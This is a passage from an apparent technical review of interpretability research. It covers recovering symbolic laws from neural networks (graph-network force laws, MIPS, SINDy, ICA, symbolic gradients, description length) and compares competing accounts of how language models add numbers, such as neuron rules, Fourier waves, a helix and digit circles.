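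Cranmer and colleagues compared four ways of training. One allowed 100 message components without restriction, and one had a bottleneck of two or three components, matching the dimensions of space. The other two kept the 100 components but added a penalty, either on their absolute values (L1) or on their departure from standard Gaussian noise (KL). The experimenters then took the two or three components with the highest variance and fitted each as a linear combination of the true force components. The R² values were:

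| System | 100 free components | Bottleneck | L1 penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charges, 2D | 0.016 | 0.947 | 0.004 | 0.185 |
| Charges, 3D | 0.013 | 0.980 | 0.002 | 0.425 |
| 1/r force, 2D | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.796 |
| 1/r force, 3D | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.332 |
| 1/r² force, 2D | 0.004 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.770 |
| 1/r² force, 3D | 0.002 | 0.994 | 0.977 | 0.214 |
| Springs, 2D | 0.032 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.883 |
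| Springs, 3D | 0.036 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.214 |

On the 2D springs, the free networks had a test loss of 0.047, against 0.046 with the bottleneck and 0.045 with the L1 penalty, so their values near zero in the first column do not mean that they failed to learn the forces. With 100 message components, φ can ignore up to 98 directions, and whatever the messages carry in those directions does not affect the loss. The components with the highest variance apparently came mostly from these ignored directions. Picking coordinates by variance fails here for the same reason as in principal component analysis.

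The L1 penalty failed on the charged particles, and the paper does not explain why. The failure did not show in the prediction error, since in three dimensions the L1 network had the lowest test loss of the four. Accurate predictions therefore do not guarantee that a particular message component is a force.

Symbolic regression on the most important message component recovered the right law in all eight systems with the bottleneck, six with the L1 penalty, four with the KL penalty and none with free messages. The KL successes look fragile. The paper's table lists the 3D springs as recovered, but its text gives a failed formula for the same case, 0.57Δy + 0.32Δz. That formula came from a different search program and omits the distance r.

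One formula from an L1 network on the 2D springs was

1.36Δy + 0.60Δx − (0.60Δx + 1.37Δy)/r − 0.0025

This is the spring law along a slanted direction. The L1 penalty generally depends on the axes, but it did not align the messages with x and y. If forces point in all directions equally often, their components have the same average size along any pair of perpendicular axes, so the penalty is the same for every such pair. It reduces the number of active components without fixing the directions of those that remain.

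The same method can find the number of components when nobody knows it in advance. Cranmer and colleagues trained an L1 network to predict how much denser the universe is at each clump of dark matter in a simulation than around it. One message component had a standard deviation of about 10⁻², and the other 99 were below 10⁻⁸. The resulting formula had an average error of 0.088, compared with 0.121 for one designed by hand. When they withheld the densest 20% of clumps from training, the formula's error on those clumps was 0.089 and the network's was 0.142, even though the network had fitted the training clumps better. A formula that only imitated the network would probably not have done better than it on unseen data.

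Tan and colleagues repeated the particle experiments in two dimensions with a new variant, pruning. It starts with 100 message components and gradually sets those with the lowest variance to zero, finishing 65% of the way through training. The right form of the law appeared in both remaining messages for all four force laws. Two of the eight formulas had flaws: one contained a small extra constant, and one for the charges lacked a Δy term:

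q₁q₂(Δx − 0.033)/((r + 0.036)r²) + 0.086

The true law has q₁q₂Δx/r³ in its place. Tan and colleagues say pruning improves on the bottleneck because it does not require knowing the number of dimensions beforehand. But they also say it continues until the messages have as many dimensions as the system, so it is unclear how one would decide when to stop pruning on an unfamiliar system.

Even with the right number of components, the messages are not uniquely determined. For the 1/r and 1/r² laws, the fitted messages contain the mass of the sending particle but not that of the receiving one. Tan and colleagues explain that the messages can carry accelerations instead of forces, because φ takes the receiver's mass as an input and can skip dividing by it. Forces and accelerations give identical predictions, so the data cannot single out either as the law inside the network.

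### Putting a trained network in normal form

Not every network has messages that one can restrict, and many are already trained. A second approach uses the freedom to change coordinates without changing the output, and picks the simplest of the equivalent networks. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated this in a method called MIPS, which turns small recurrent networks into Python programs. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a hidden state h. In the simplest case, the update is

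h_new = Wh + Vx + b

where x is the current input, and the output depends on Uh + c. For any invertible matrix A, we can replace h by Ah, W by AWA⁻¹, V by AV, b by Ab and U by UA⁻¹, and every output stays the same. MIPS uses this freedom in five steps:

1. **Whitening** rescales the hidden state so that it has the same typical size in every direction. Its only purpose is to make the next step numerically stable.
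2. **Jordan normal form** chooses a basis in which W is as close to diagonal as possible. If W is diagonal, each hidden number evolves without the others. Some matrices cannot be made diagonal, and they keep ones just above the diagonal, each linking one hidden number to the next.
3. **Toeplitz** uses the changes of basis that leave each linked block of W as it is, and chooses the one that makes V simplest.
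4. **De-biasing** removes any part of the offset b that W would send to zero, and adjusts c to compensate.
5. **Quantisation** rounds every weight within 0.01 of a whole number to that number.

One network had learned to output the sum of the last five inputs. Without these steps, its program updated five hidden numbers with lines such as b ← b − c − d − e + x + 480. With them, the first hidden number stored the current input, each of the others copied the one before it, and the output was a + b + c + d + e. The normal form suits this task well because a chain of copies is a linked block of the kind in step 2.

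However, the normal form is sensitive to small changes in the matrix. Changing one corner entry of that five-by-five copying matrix from 0 to 0.00001 makes it diagonalisable, with eigenvalues of magnitude 0.1, and the chain of copies disappears from the exact normal form. A practical method therefore needs some tolerance for training error.

MIPS next looks for whole numbers in the hidden states. If one hidden coordinate takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, all the gaps are multiples of 1.5, so the states are 0.2 + 1.5k with k = 1, 2, 4 and 5. In several dimensions, the states form a slanted grid, and MIPS finds the grid's edges similarly. Michaud and colleagues report that networks usually stored n integers along n directions that were not at right angles, with an added offset. A rotation could not have put each integer on its own axis, because rotations preserve angles.

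A grid restricts the basis much more than a continuous set of points does, but still leaves some choice. If a and b are whole numbers, so are a and a + b, and both pairs describe the same grid. MIPS selects the shortest edges. It then fits formulas to the update and the output, using rounded linear regression where possible and a brute-force symbolic search otherwise.

The method solved 32 of 62 tasks. The benchmark included only tasks that a network had learned perfectly, so all 30 failures occurred during extraction. In some cases, noise or curvature led the method to assign the wrong integers to a few states. In others, such as finding the most frequent digit, the network used continuous quantities. Michaud and colleagues say that the normal-form steps sometimes determined whether a task succeeded, but they don't say how often, so it is hard to know how many of the 32 successes depended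 on the choice of basis.

It is also unclear how to extend the idea to transformers. A recurrent network applies the same W at every step, so it makes sense to look for the basis in which W is simplest. A standard transformer has different matrices in every layer, and a basis that simplifies one of them may complicate others.

### Training coordinates and equations jointly

In both approaches so far, the formula has no influence on the coordinates, because symbolic regression comes last. The Lorenz experiment described earlier has the same limitation, and its learned coordinates turned seven terms into 26. The SINDy autoencoder, which Champion and colleagues introduced in 2019, lets the equations shape the coordinates during training. SINDy is a method for finding equations of motion by sparse regression on a list of candidate terms. The combined method works as follows:

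1. An encoder compresses the measurements x into a few coordinates z, and a decoder rebuilds x from z.
2. The researcher lists candidate terms, for example 1, z₁, z₂, z₁², z₁z₂ and so on.
3. The model writes the rate of change of each coordinate as a weighted sum of these terms.
4. Training minimises the reconstruction error, the error in the predicted rates of change, and a penalty on the absolute values of the weights, all at once.
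5. At intervals, the procedure deletes terms with small weights.

With three coordinates and terms up to the second degree, each equation has ten candidate terms, which makes 30 weights in all. The Lorenz equations use only seven of these, so a rotation that mixes the coordinates usually raises the number of terms, and the penalty then favours rotating back. The scheme does not require the law to involve time, so one could also encode a layer's activations and look for a sparse formula for the model's output.

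The network can also lower its penalty without simplifying the law, by enlarging the coordinates and having the decoder undo the enlargement. If all coordinates become ten times larger, a term such as z₁z₂ in the formula for the rate of change of z₃ needs only a tenth of its weight, because the product grows a hundredfold and the rate only tenfold. In the Lorenz equations, the two products would then have weights of 0.1. A rule that deletes weights below 0.2 would remove both and leave a linear system, which cannot be chaotic. Fixing the variance of each coordinate prevents this rescaling.

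Tan and colleagues compare the SINDy autoencoder with their own method, which needs no list of terms and can return any formula its search can construct. Their encoder is a single linear layer, whereas the SINDy autoencoder allows an unconstrained network. An unconstrained network helps when the useful coordinates are nonlinear functions of the activations, but it can also capture part of the relationship that the formula appears to describe.

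### Rotating the activations after training

The simplest option is to leave the network unchanged and rotate a few important directions, such as the leading principal components, until the coordinates look simple.

For a quadratic law, one can calculate the right rotation. Earlier, a rotation by 45° turned y = x₁² into ½u₁² + u₁u₂ + ½u₂². Put the coefficients of the squares on the diagonal of a symmetric matrix and half of each cross coefficient on either side:

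M = [½ ½; ½ ½]

If we use the eigenvectors of M as axes, the cross terms vanish and the eigenvalues are the new coefficients. In this example, the eigenvalues are 1 and 0, and the eigenvector for 1 is (1, 1)/√2, which is the original x₁ axis. With ten axes, we first have to fit 55 coefficients by least squares. If two eigenvalues are equal, any rotation of their axes within the plane they span gives an equally short law.

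Other methods choose the basis using only the distribution of the activations. Varimax, a method from psychological testing, usually rotates components so that each one has a few large weights and many small ones. Applying it to the coordinates on each input instead of the weights maximises the variance of the squared coordinates, which favours coordinates that are near zero on most inputs and large on a few.

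Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that the activations are a mixture of independent sources. A mixture of independent variables is generally closer to a Gaussian than the variables themselves, so ICA first whitens the data and then searches for the rotation that makes the coordinates least Gaussian. Kurtosis is one measure of how non-Gaussian a coordinate is. Suppose two independent features are each active on 1% of inputs, with standard Gaussian strength when active. Each feature has a kurtosis of 300, but an equal mixture of the two has a kurtosis of about 152, so kurtosis clearly distinguishes the correct axes from the mixed one.

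ICA can recover the original axes only if at most one source is Gaussian. Any rotation of two independent Gaussian variables with equal variance gives another pair of independent Gaussian variables, so no statistic can identify the original pair. A single Gaussian source is acceptable because the other sources determine its direction.

ICA and varimax can choose different axes when a layer represents numbers. In the earlier example, a layer carried n and sin n with equal variance, and principal component analysis could not separate them. If n covers a long range evenly, its kurtosis is 1.8, and that of sin n is 1.5. Mixing them equally gives two coordinates with a kurtosis of about 2.3, closer to the Gaussian value of 3. ICA maximises the distance from 3 in either direction, so it returns n and sin n. Varimax on the values maximises kurtosis itself, so it returns the equal mixtures, which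 are the worst axes for a short law.

Neither method can determine the phase of a circle, because every rotation of cos wn and sin wn has a kurtosis of 1.5. ICA in this form also cannot undo superposition, because it returns no more components than there are dimensions.

### Formulas that ignore a neuron's scale

Rotation changes which quantities a coordinate mixes, but a single neuron can also distort one quantity. Suppose a neuron computes φ(g(x)), where g is a short formula in several inputs and φ is a complicated increasing function. Ordinary symbolic regression has to describe φ and g together. Wetzel (2024), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients*, removes φ by looking at gradients. The gradient of the neuron's value f is

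∇f = φ′(g)∇g

so φ changes the length of the gradient but not its direction. For example, the gradients of x² + v² and of (x² + v²)³ point the same way at every point. The method divides the neuron's gradient by its length at many inputs, then searches for a formula whose normalised gradients match.

Wetzel also proves the converse, that if the directions agree everywhere, one function is an invertible rescaling of the other. The proof requires smooth functions and inputs that fill a connected region without holes. Wetzel recommends removing a classifier's final sigmoid and avoiding ReLU, because both cause numerical problems in the gradients.

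Patel and Wetzel (2025), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Latent Spaces with Symbolic Gradients*, applied this to networks that learn to tell whether two measurements belong together, such as two moments in the motion of one particle. To do this, a network has to find something that stays constant, such as the energy. In one system the energy was ½v² + ½x² + exp(x + 1), and the search returned

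v² + x² + exp(x + 1.684)

Doubling the true energy gives v² + x² + exp(x + 1.693), so the formula is right up to a factor of 2 and a small error in one constant. All 12 test cases produced the expected quantity up to such changes. For the determinant of a matrix, the formula had the opposite sign. The matching rule distinguishes g from −g, so it returns whichever increases with the neuron.

When the two matrices in each pair had the same trace and determinant, the network learned the trace. Patel and Wetzel then gave every matrix in each comparison the same trace, which made the trace useless for the task, and the network learned the determinant. The choice of data determined which quantity the network learned, as the choice of basis does in other cases.

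The method cannot help with a law in one variable. If the only input is a number n, the normalised gradient of any increasing function is 1, so n, log n and n³ all match perfectly. The method therefore cannot show whether a model spaces numbers evenly or logarithmically. Prompts with whole numbers are also a problem, because there is no gradient between 37 and 38.

### Charging for the basis

When a formula's variables are themselves fitted, the formula's length understates how much was fitted. For example, the node count of a ten-node formula in three learned directions of a 4,096-dimensional layer leaves out the 3 × 4,096 = 12,288 fitted numbers in those directions.

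Description length puts both on one scale by counting the bits needed to write down the formula, the basis and the remaining errors. If each node is one of 16 symbols, it takes 4 bits, and ten nodes take 40. A number fitted to N samples typically has an error proportional to 1/√N, so digits beyond that are worthless, and the usual charge is ½ log₂ N bits. With 10,000 samples, that is 6.6 bits per number. The cost of specifying the three variables then depends heavily on where they come from:

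| Three variables | Bits |
|---|---|
| Neurons, chosen from 4,096 | 33 |
| Latents, chosen from an existing dictionary of 16,384 | 39 |
| Fitted directions that use 20 neurons each | about 935 |
| Fitted directions that use all the neurons | about 81,600 |

In the last row, the basis takes about 2,000 times as many bits to specify as the formula. Using it shortens the total description only if better predictions save more bits than that. If the errors are Gaussian, a law with R² = 0.9 saves ½ log₂ 10 = 1.66 bits per sample, or 16,600 bits over 10,000 samples. This is far fewer than the basis takes, and the savings would not match it until about 59,000 samples. If the variables were three neurons, a law with the same accuracy would save as many bits as the variables and the formula's symbols take in fewer than 50 samples.

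The entry for latents is low only because it leaves out the dictionary's weights. An autoencoder with 16,384 latents on this layer has about 134 million of them. Leaving them out is reasonable if researchers trained the autoencoder without this law in mind and use it for many laws, but not if they tuned it until the law appeared. The same reasoning applies to principal components, which depend on the activations but not on the output.

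The count also penalizes some learned bases too heavily. A ridge penalty keeps many of the 12,288 numbers close to zero, so they carry less information than freely fitted ones. In the graph networks with a two-component bottleneck, the unknown mixture has only four numbers if it is the same for every particle. A short force law in those coordinates is therefore much better evidence than an equally short law in three free directions of a language model.

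### When the map does the computing

If the map from activations to coordinates can be any nonlinear function, the length of the formula no longer measures the law's complexity. For any output y, one can define a coordinate z that equals y, which shortens the law to y = z but moves all the complexity into the definition of z.

Causal tests, such as the swaps in distributed alignment search, do not automatically prevent this. Suppose that a network adds two digits, a and b, and that one layer stores them separately. For any scrambling π of the ten digits, we can propose that the network stores u = π(a), then unscrambles u and adds b. A nonlinear map can compute u from the activations. Swapping u between two inputs has the same effect as swapping a, so the proposal passes every test, whichever of the 3,628,800 possible scramblings we choose.

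Sutter and colleagues argued far more generally in 2025 that unrestricted nonlinear maps can match a network to almost any algorithm. If a layer gives every input its own activation vector, a flexible enough map can act as a lookup table, assigning each vector whatever values the algorithm's variables should have. If the rest of the network can produce every required answer from some activation vector, the map can also send each combination of swapped values to a vector that gives the right answer. A perfect score is then evidence of the map's flexibility and provides little information about the network.

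One reply is to allow only linear maps, as the original form of distributed alignment search does. This rules out nearly all the scramblings above, but it assumes that networks store variables along straight lines. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, however, the character count lies on a curve, and position along it is not a linear function of the activations.

Another reply is to test the map on values left out of its training. A map that reads the value a along a direction can place two held-out digits, but a map that has learned a scrambling from the other eight has no basis for placing them. This test works only if the held-out values are really new, because a flexible map can interpolate between neighbouring values in its training data.

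Limiting the map's description length is less rigid than requiring the map to be linear. Writing down a scrambling of ten digits takes only 22 bits, so with so few values even an absurd map has a short description. Scrambling the numbers from 0 to 999 takes about 8,500 bits, while an angle in a known plane takes only a short formula. By this standard, a curved coordinate is acceptable if its definition is short, and researchers who propose one should report the description length of the map alongside that of the law.

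## One computation in several bases: addition in language models

Pretrained language models learn to add as a by-product of predicting text, and researchers have described how they do it using at least five activation bases. Several of the resulting laws are the same law in different coordinates, although they look unrelated.

| Basis | Main model | Numbers added or probed | Where | Form of the law |
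|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Llama 3 8B | 0 to 300 | MLPs from layer 16, last token | If-then rules about a, b or the answer |
| Frequencies | GPT-2-XL, fine-tuned on addition | 0 to 260 | Last 15 of 48 layers | Waves over the candidate answers |
| Principal components | GPT-J | 0 to 99 | All layers | A line plus four circles |
| Digit probes | Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B | Up to 2,000 | Layer 3 onwards | One circle per decimal digit |
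| Transcoder latents | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 to 99 | All layers | Tables of digit pairs, plus rough sizes |

### Rules on single neurons

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) used activation patching to find the parts of Llama 3 8B that matter for prompts such as "226 − 68 =". This method copies an activation from one prompt's run into another's and measures how the answer changes. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last token, where the MLPs from layer 16 onwards produce the answer. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of those layers are enough for this step.

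They then plotted each of these neurons against both numbers and compared the plots with a list of rules. A rule can concern a range, a remainder, a digit pattern (such as 1 in the hundreds place and 2 in the units place) or two equal numbers. For example, one neuron is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of answers in that range. For each operator, 91% of the 3,200 neurons matched at least one rule.

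The matching test is stricter for some rules than for others. A neuron matches a rule that covers k prompts if the rule covers at least 60% of the k prompts on which the neuron is most active. "The first number is even" covers half of all prompts, so a neuron unrelated to parity would score about 50%. "The first number ends in 8" covers a tenth of all prompts, so 60% is hard to reach by chance. The 91% figure therefore includes both strong matches and some that may be weak.

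Interventions give better support. When Nikankin and colleagues set all the neurons for one rule to zero, accuracy on prompts that satisfy the rule fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it fell less on other prompts. They conclude that the model adds up many small contributions from unrelated rules, rather than following one algorithm or recalling memorised sums.

### Waves over the candidate answers

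In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on addition problems until it answered 99.74% of held-out problems correctly. They multiplied the output of each attention and MLP block by the model's output matrix to get the block's contribution to the score of every candidate answer. They then used a Fourier transform across the candidates to split this contribution into waves, so the variable in these laws is the candidate answer rather than the numbers in the prompt.

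The strongest short waves had periods near 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, and the long waves had periods of up to 520. Long waves favour numbers close to the correct sum, and short waves distinguish between those numbers. For the prompt "Put together 15 and 93", the five largest waves in the final scores were enough to select 108.

Filtering the short waves out of all MLP outputs did not reduce accuracy, and neither did filtering the long waves out of all attention outputs. Zhou and colleagues infer that MLPs mainly approximate the size of the answer, while attention mainly determines remainders, such as whether the answer is even. The same network trained on addition from scratch had no short waves and was less accurate, but it reached perfect test accuracy when it started with pretrained token embeddings.

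### A helix in the principal components

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, fitted a law to the activations themselves. For a number a, they write the residual stream at its token as

h(a) = c₀a + Σ_T [c_T cos(2πa/T) + s_T sin(2πa/T)], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

where c₀, c_T and s_T are fitted vectors. With one period, this is an ordinary helix, which moves along a line while going round a circle. Here four circles share one line. The formula has nine functions of a, but sin(2πa/2) is zero at every whole number, so only eight of them do any work.

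To fit the formula at a given layer, they reduced the activations to 100 principal components, found the coefficients by least squares and mapped the result back to the full space. They chose the periods 2, 5 and 10 from peaks in the Fourier spectrum after the model's first layer. They added a period of 100 because that wave was strong and because it suits a decimal number system. The period of 100 has the weakest support of the four, since smooth data over 100 numbers produce a wave of that length anyway. The paper's control of shuffling the order of the numbers also removes the smoothness, so it cannot show whether the wave reflects anything more than smoothness.

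The main test was again activation patching. The experimenters ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number, replaced the activation at that number's token, and measured how much the score of the correct answer rose. The table gives the rise at the best layer:

| Replacement | Rise in score |
|---|---|
| Real activation for the correct number | 8.34 |
| Line and four circles | 7.21 |
| Four circles without the line | 6.83 |
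| First nine principal components of the real activation | 6.13 |
| Ninth-degree polynomial in a | 3.09 |

The helix recovered 86% of the full effect and nine principal components recovered 73%, so again the directions of highest variance were not the most relevant ones. The helix also did better than the components on numbers left out of the fit. It did worse on some other tasks, scoring 4.55 against 5.24 on whole-number division by 5 and 5.16 against 6.65 on multiplication by 1.5. The activations therefore contain information about numbers that the helix does not capture.

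At the last token, a helix in a + b fits the activations well, and at some layers it fits better than 27 principal components do. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J computes this helix by rotating the helix for a by the angle for b, as on a clock. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the two helices to the last token. MLPs 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and MLPs 19 to 27 turn it into answer scores. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two angles.

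### A circle for every digit

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, used labels instead of components. For a digit t, their circular probe is a linear map from the activation to two numbers, fitted to cos(2πt/10) and sin(2πt/10). The angle of the output gives the digit. The probes recovered every digit of held-out numbers 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, averaged over layers from 3 onwards. In most other number bases, accuracy was below 20%.

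A probe that used a single circle with 2,000 positions for the whole value succeeded less than 1% of the time. Neighbouring numbers on such a circle are only 0.18° apart, so this failure shows that the probe is imprecise and doesn't rule out that the model represents size. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) also found a circular layout of digits in deeper layers. In those layers, its linear probes did poorly on sums of three-digit numbers, while its other probes recovered the model's output with high accuracy.

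To test whether the model uses the digit circles, Levy and Geva gave Llama prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and reversed the two probe directions for one digit at layer 3. This should add 5 to the digit modulo 10, so editing the tens digit should turn 375 into 325. The model gave exactly the intended answer in 10% to 15% of cases, compared with under 1% for a similar edit along a linear probe. About half of the answers were close, such as having the changed digit off by one.

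### Lookup tables in a transcoder

A transcoder is related to a sparse autoencoder, but it approximates a computation instead of reconstructing a vector. It takes the input to an MLP and learns to predict the MLP's output through a few active latents. In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent reads at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). For 36 + 59, they traced two parallel routes through the latents. One route estimates the answer's rough size, and the other works on last digits. The last-digit route includes a latent that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and that supports answers ending in 5, like one cell of an addition table. Together the two routes give 95. The researchers tested the routes by suppressing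 groups of latents and measuring the effects on later latents and on the answer.

### What a neuron reading the helix responds to

The rules, the waves and the table are closer than they look. Take a neuron that reads only the period-10 circle, at the angle for the digit 8. Before the nonlinearity, its value is

cos(2π(a − 8)/10) − θ

where θ is a threshold. The cosine is 1 if a ends in 8, 0.81 if it ends in 7 or 9, 0.31 if it ends in 6 or 0, and negative otherwise. After a ReLU, the active digits depend on the threshold:

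| Threshold θ | Last digits for which the neuron is active |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 7, 8, 9 |
| 0 | 6, 7, 8, 9, 0 |

With the highest threshold, the neuron follows the rule "a ends in 8" exactly. Nikankin and colleagues show such a neuron in Llama's first MLP. A neuron reading the period-5 circle instead responds to a remainder after division by 5, and one reading the period-2 circle responds to odd or even numbers. A neuron reading the period-100 circle, centred on 50 with a threshold of 0.81, follows a range rule and is active from 41 to 59.

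A wave is the shorter description of the example neuron before the nonlinearity, and a rule is the shorter one after it. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted GPT-J's neurons before the nonlinearity, using a line and four waves for each of a, b and a + b, while Nikankin and colleagues matched rules to the values after it. Before the ReLU, the example neuron needs one wave and an offset. Afterwards it is nonzero for only one of the ten possible last digits, and the period-10 wave explains only 22% of its variance. Periods 5, 10/3 and 2.5 explain another 22% each, and period 2 explains the remaining 11%.

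The test for rules uses only the ranking of a neuron's values, which makes rules and cosines even harder to tell apart. A pure cosine with a period of 10 that peaks at 8 has its highest tenth of values at numbers ending in 8, so it would pass as a last-digit rule with a perfect score, even without any threshold.

Lookup tables follow when a neuron multiplies two readings, as the gated neurons in Llama do. Let one reading peak when a ends in 6 and the other when b ends in 9. With w = 2π/10, their product is

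cos w(a − 6) cos w(b − 9) = ½ cos w(a + b − 15) + ½ cos w(a − b + 3)

The first wave on the right peaks whenever the sum ends in 5, as the table requires. The product is also 1 when a ends in 1 and b ends in 4, which again gives a sum ending in 5, because both cosines are then −1. Other neurons can cancel the unwanted wave in a − b. For example, a neuron tuned to 7 and 8 has the same wave in a + b but a different one in a − b. Small modular-addition networks cancel the unwanted wave by pooling neurons in this way.

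A complete table for adding two last digits has 100 cells, one for each pair of digits. If each digit is instead represented as an angle on a period-10 circle, the cosine and sine of the sum's angle can each be computed from two products of the digits' cosines and sines, so four products cover all 100 pairs.

Digit circles also translate into the helix. If a = 10t + u, with tens digit t and last digit u, its angle on the period-100 circle is

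2πa/100 = 2πt/10 + 2πu/100

Measured in steps of one tens digit, that angle is t + u/10. Subtracting 0.45, the average of u/10, leaves a value within 0.45 of t, so rounding gives the right digit. A probe for tens digits could therefore succeed even if the model stored only a smooth wave. With noise, the probe's errors should cluster at numbers ending in 0 and 9 if the model stores a smooth wave, but should be spread evenly across final digits if it has a separate circle for tens digits.

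The helix account may also explain why reversing a digit circle so often fails. Adding 5 to the last digit should reverse the period-10 and period-2 waves and leave the period-5 wave unchanged. The edit targets only the period-10 wave, so the period-2 wave still favors digits with the original parity. If all three waves are equally strong, the best-scoring digit is 4 or 6 steps from the original instead of the intended 5. If the period-2 wave is weak, the edit works. Levy and Geva suggest other causes, such as secondary representations or information that has moved on before layer 3.

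### Twenty-eight neurons in Llama 3.1 8B

The most direct evidence connecting neurons and waves comes from prompts about the calendar. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama works out the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. Llama represents the months on a circle, but it does not find the answer by rotating that circle.

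They used distributed alignment search and found that Llama 3.1 8B combines the two inputs at the MLP in layer 18, whether it is adding months, weekdays, hours or plain numbers. Copying the relevant subspace from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum made the model answer 14, which is 6 + 8, since August is the eighth month. This method also recovered the correct sum for many month questions that the model got wrong. The circle of months appears at the last token only from about layer 22, after the addition. A period-12 wave could therefore fit some of the model's activations very well without describing how the model adds.

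Feucht and colleagues next looked for neurons in layer 18 that write to the subspace for the sum. They selected neurons whose output vectors kept more than 40% of their length when projected onto the subspace. This gave 28 neurons, or 0.2% of the layer. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%, while zeroing all the others in that layer reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into separate groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to the circle that shares its period. By the count above, exact multiplication would take 21 products for these six periods (one for parity and four for each of the others), which is not far from 28.

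The selection method favours neurons that write to these circles, because the circles probably make up much of the subspace. But it doesn't force the neurons' activity to be periodic, and the test with all other neurons removed is independent evidence. For calendar prompts, about 17 of the 28 neurons read one input through the gate and the other through the second factor, as in the product above. For plain sums, all of them read a mixture of both.

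Individually, these neurons look like rules. Two of them respond to parity, and zeroing only those two shifts probability from the correct answer to its neighbours of the wrong parity. Together, the neurons carry out a regular calculation, which contradicts the picture of unrelated rules, at least for this layer.

Probes for the waves can also be used to change the model's answers. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on sums, then used them in calendar prompts to set the waves with the relevant periods to match a new total. This moved the answers to the intended month, day or hour. They had to amplify the waves tenfold, so the activations probably still contained other information about the original total.

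### Where the accounts disagree

Some neurons follow rules that have no counterpart in the helix. One neuron in Llama's first MLP is active for numbers near 17 and near 170, which share digits but have different positions on all four circles. Another responds when the result of a subtraction is a multiple of 8, and no combination of waves with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 has a period of 8. Llama may compute sums with waves even though many of its neurons track other properties of numbers.

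The accounts also leave different amounts unexplained, though their scales are hard to compare. In GPT-J, 4,587 neurons, about 1% of the total, are enough to answer 80% of the tested prompts. Replacing their values with the fitted waves retains roughly 75% of that performance. Each neuron's fit has 27 parameters, about 124,000 in total, so the description of the neurons is long even though the formula for the helix is short. In the rule account, 9% of the important neurons match no rule. The helix for a + b fits Llama 3.1 8B less well than GPT-J, and Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that Llama's gated MLPs allow additional methods.

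Researchers also disagree over which blocks compute remainders. Zhou and colleagues attribute the calculation to attention, while the studies of GPT-J and Llama attribute it mainly to MLPs. Part of this disagreement may come from the method, because measuring contributions to the answer scores credits the block that writes a wave last, even if another block computed it. In GPT-J, for example, some attention heads in layers 24 to 26 take the finished helix for the sum from earlier MLPs and write it to the scores.

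Wrong answers offer a test that does not depend on a choice of basis. If a model added on a plain number line, most errors would be off by 1 or 2. On the helix, a candidate that is wrong by e gets a score of

cos(2πe/2) + cos(2πe/5) + cos(2πe/10) + cos(2πe/100)

if the four waves have equal strength. The correct answer scores 4, errors of 10 score 3.81, errors of 20 score 3.31, and errors of 1 only 1.12. Among GPT-J's wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were too low by 10 and 27.9% too high by 10. A failure to carry would also produce answers that are too low by 10, but these were not significantly more common when the last digits added up to more than 10.

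Digit circles and a helix predict similar errors. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100, and with four to eight numbers about 80% of its errors affected a single digit. These errors are evidence against a plain number line, but they don't distinguish digit circles from a helix. The rule account predicts less about which wrong answer appears. It predicts weaker support from the rules on prompts the model gets wrong. Nikankin and colleagues found a slight difference in that direction, although more rules applied to the failed prompts than to the successful ones.

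A number line can fit a model's activations very well and still be too imprecise for exact addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's activations with an R² of 0.997, which leaves a typical error of about 1.6 over the numbers 0 to 99. For sums below 100, adding positions along the line gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time.

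These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the basis, because the models, prompts and numbers also differ. Even the same model, GPT-J, answered 80.5% of sums correctly in the helix study and 23% in the rule study. The helix study used numbers up to 99 and added an instruction to output only a number. The rule study gave bare sums with numbers up to 300, and only about 11% of such pairs have both numbers below 100. GPT-J's first principal component also jumps at 100, so the model may represent three-digit numbers differently. Fitting every basis to the same activations would remove these differences.

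Multiplication is a harder test for these accounts. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested five small models on 16,991 products. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity as the correct one 92.7% of the time, against 44.4% by chance. Waves of equal amplitude with periods 2, 5 and 10 would favour such errors, since a digit off by 2 or 4 scores 0.5 and one off by 1 scores 0.12. But the rate was only 69.5% in Qwen3.5-0.8B, and it was at chance in Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 4 E2B. Those last two models got most products wrong, which may hide the effect. Bolton and colleagues did not examine activations, so the link to a parity wave is a guess.

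They also tried a model of addition errors by Wen and colleagues, in which noise pushes a carry across a boundary and changes a digit by 1. On two-digit products it predicted the error rate worse than a constant would (R² = −1.74), though most errors in the highest columns were off by one. This law for addition errors therefore does not hold for multiplication as a whole, even in the same kind of model.

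### What a shared spectrum fails to show

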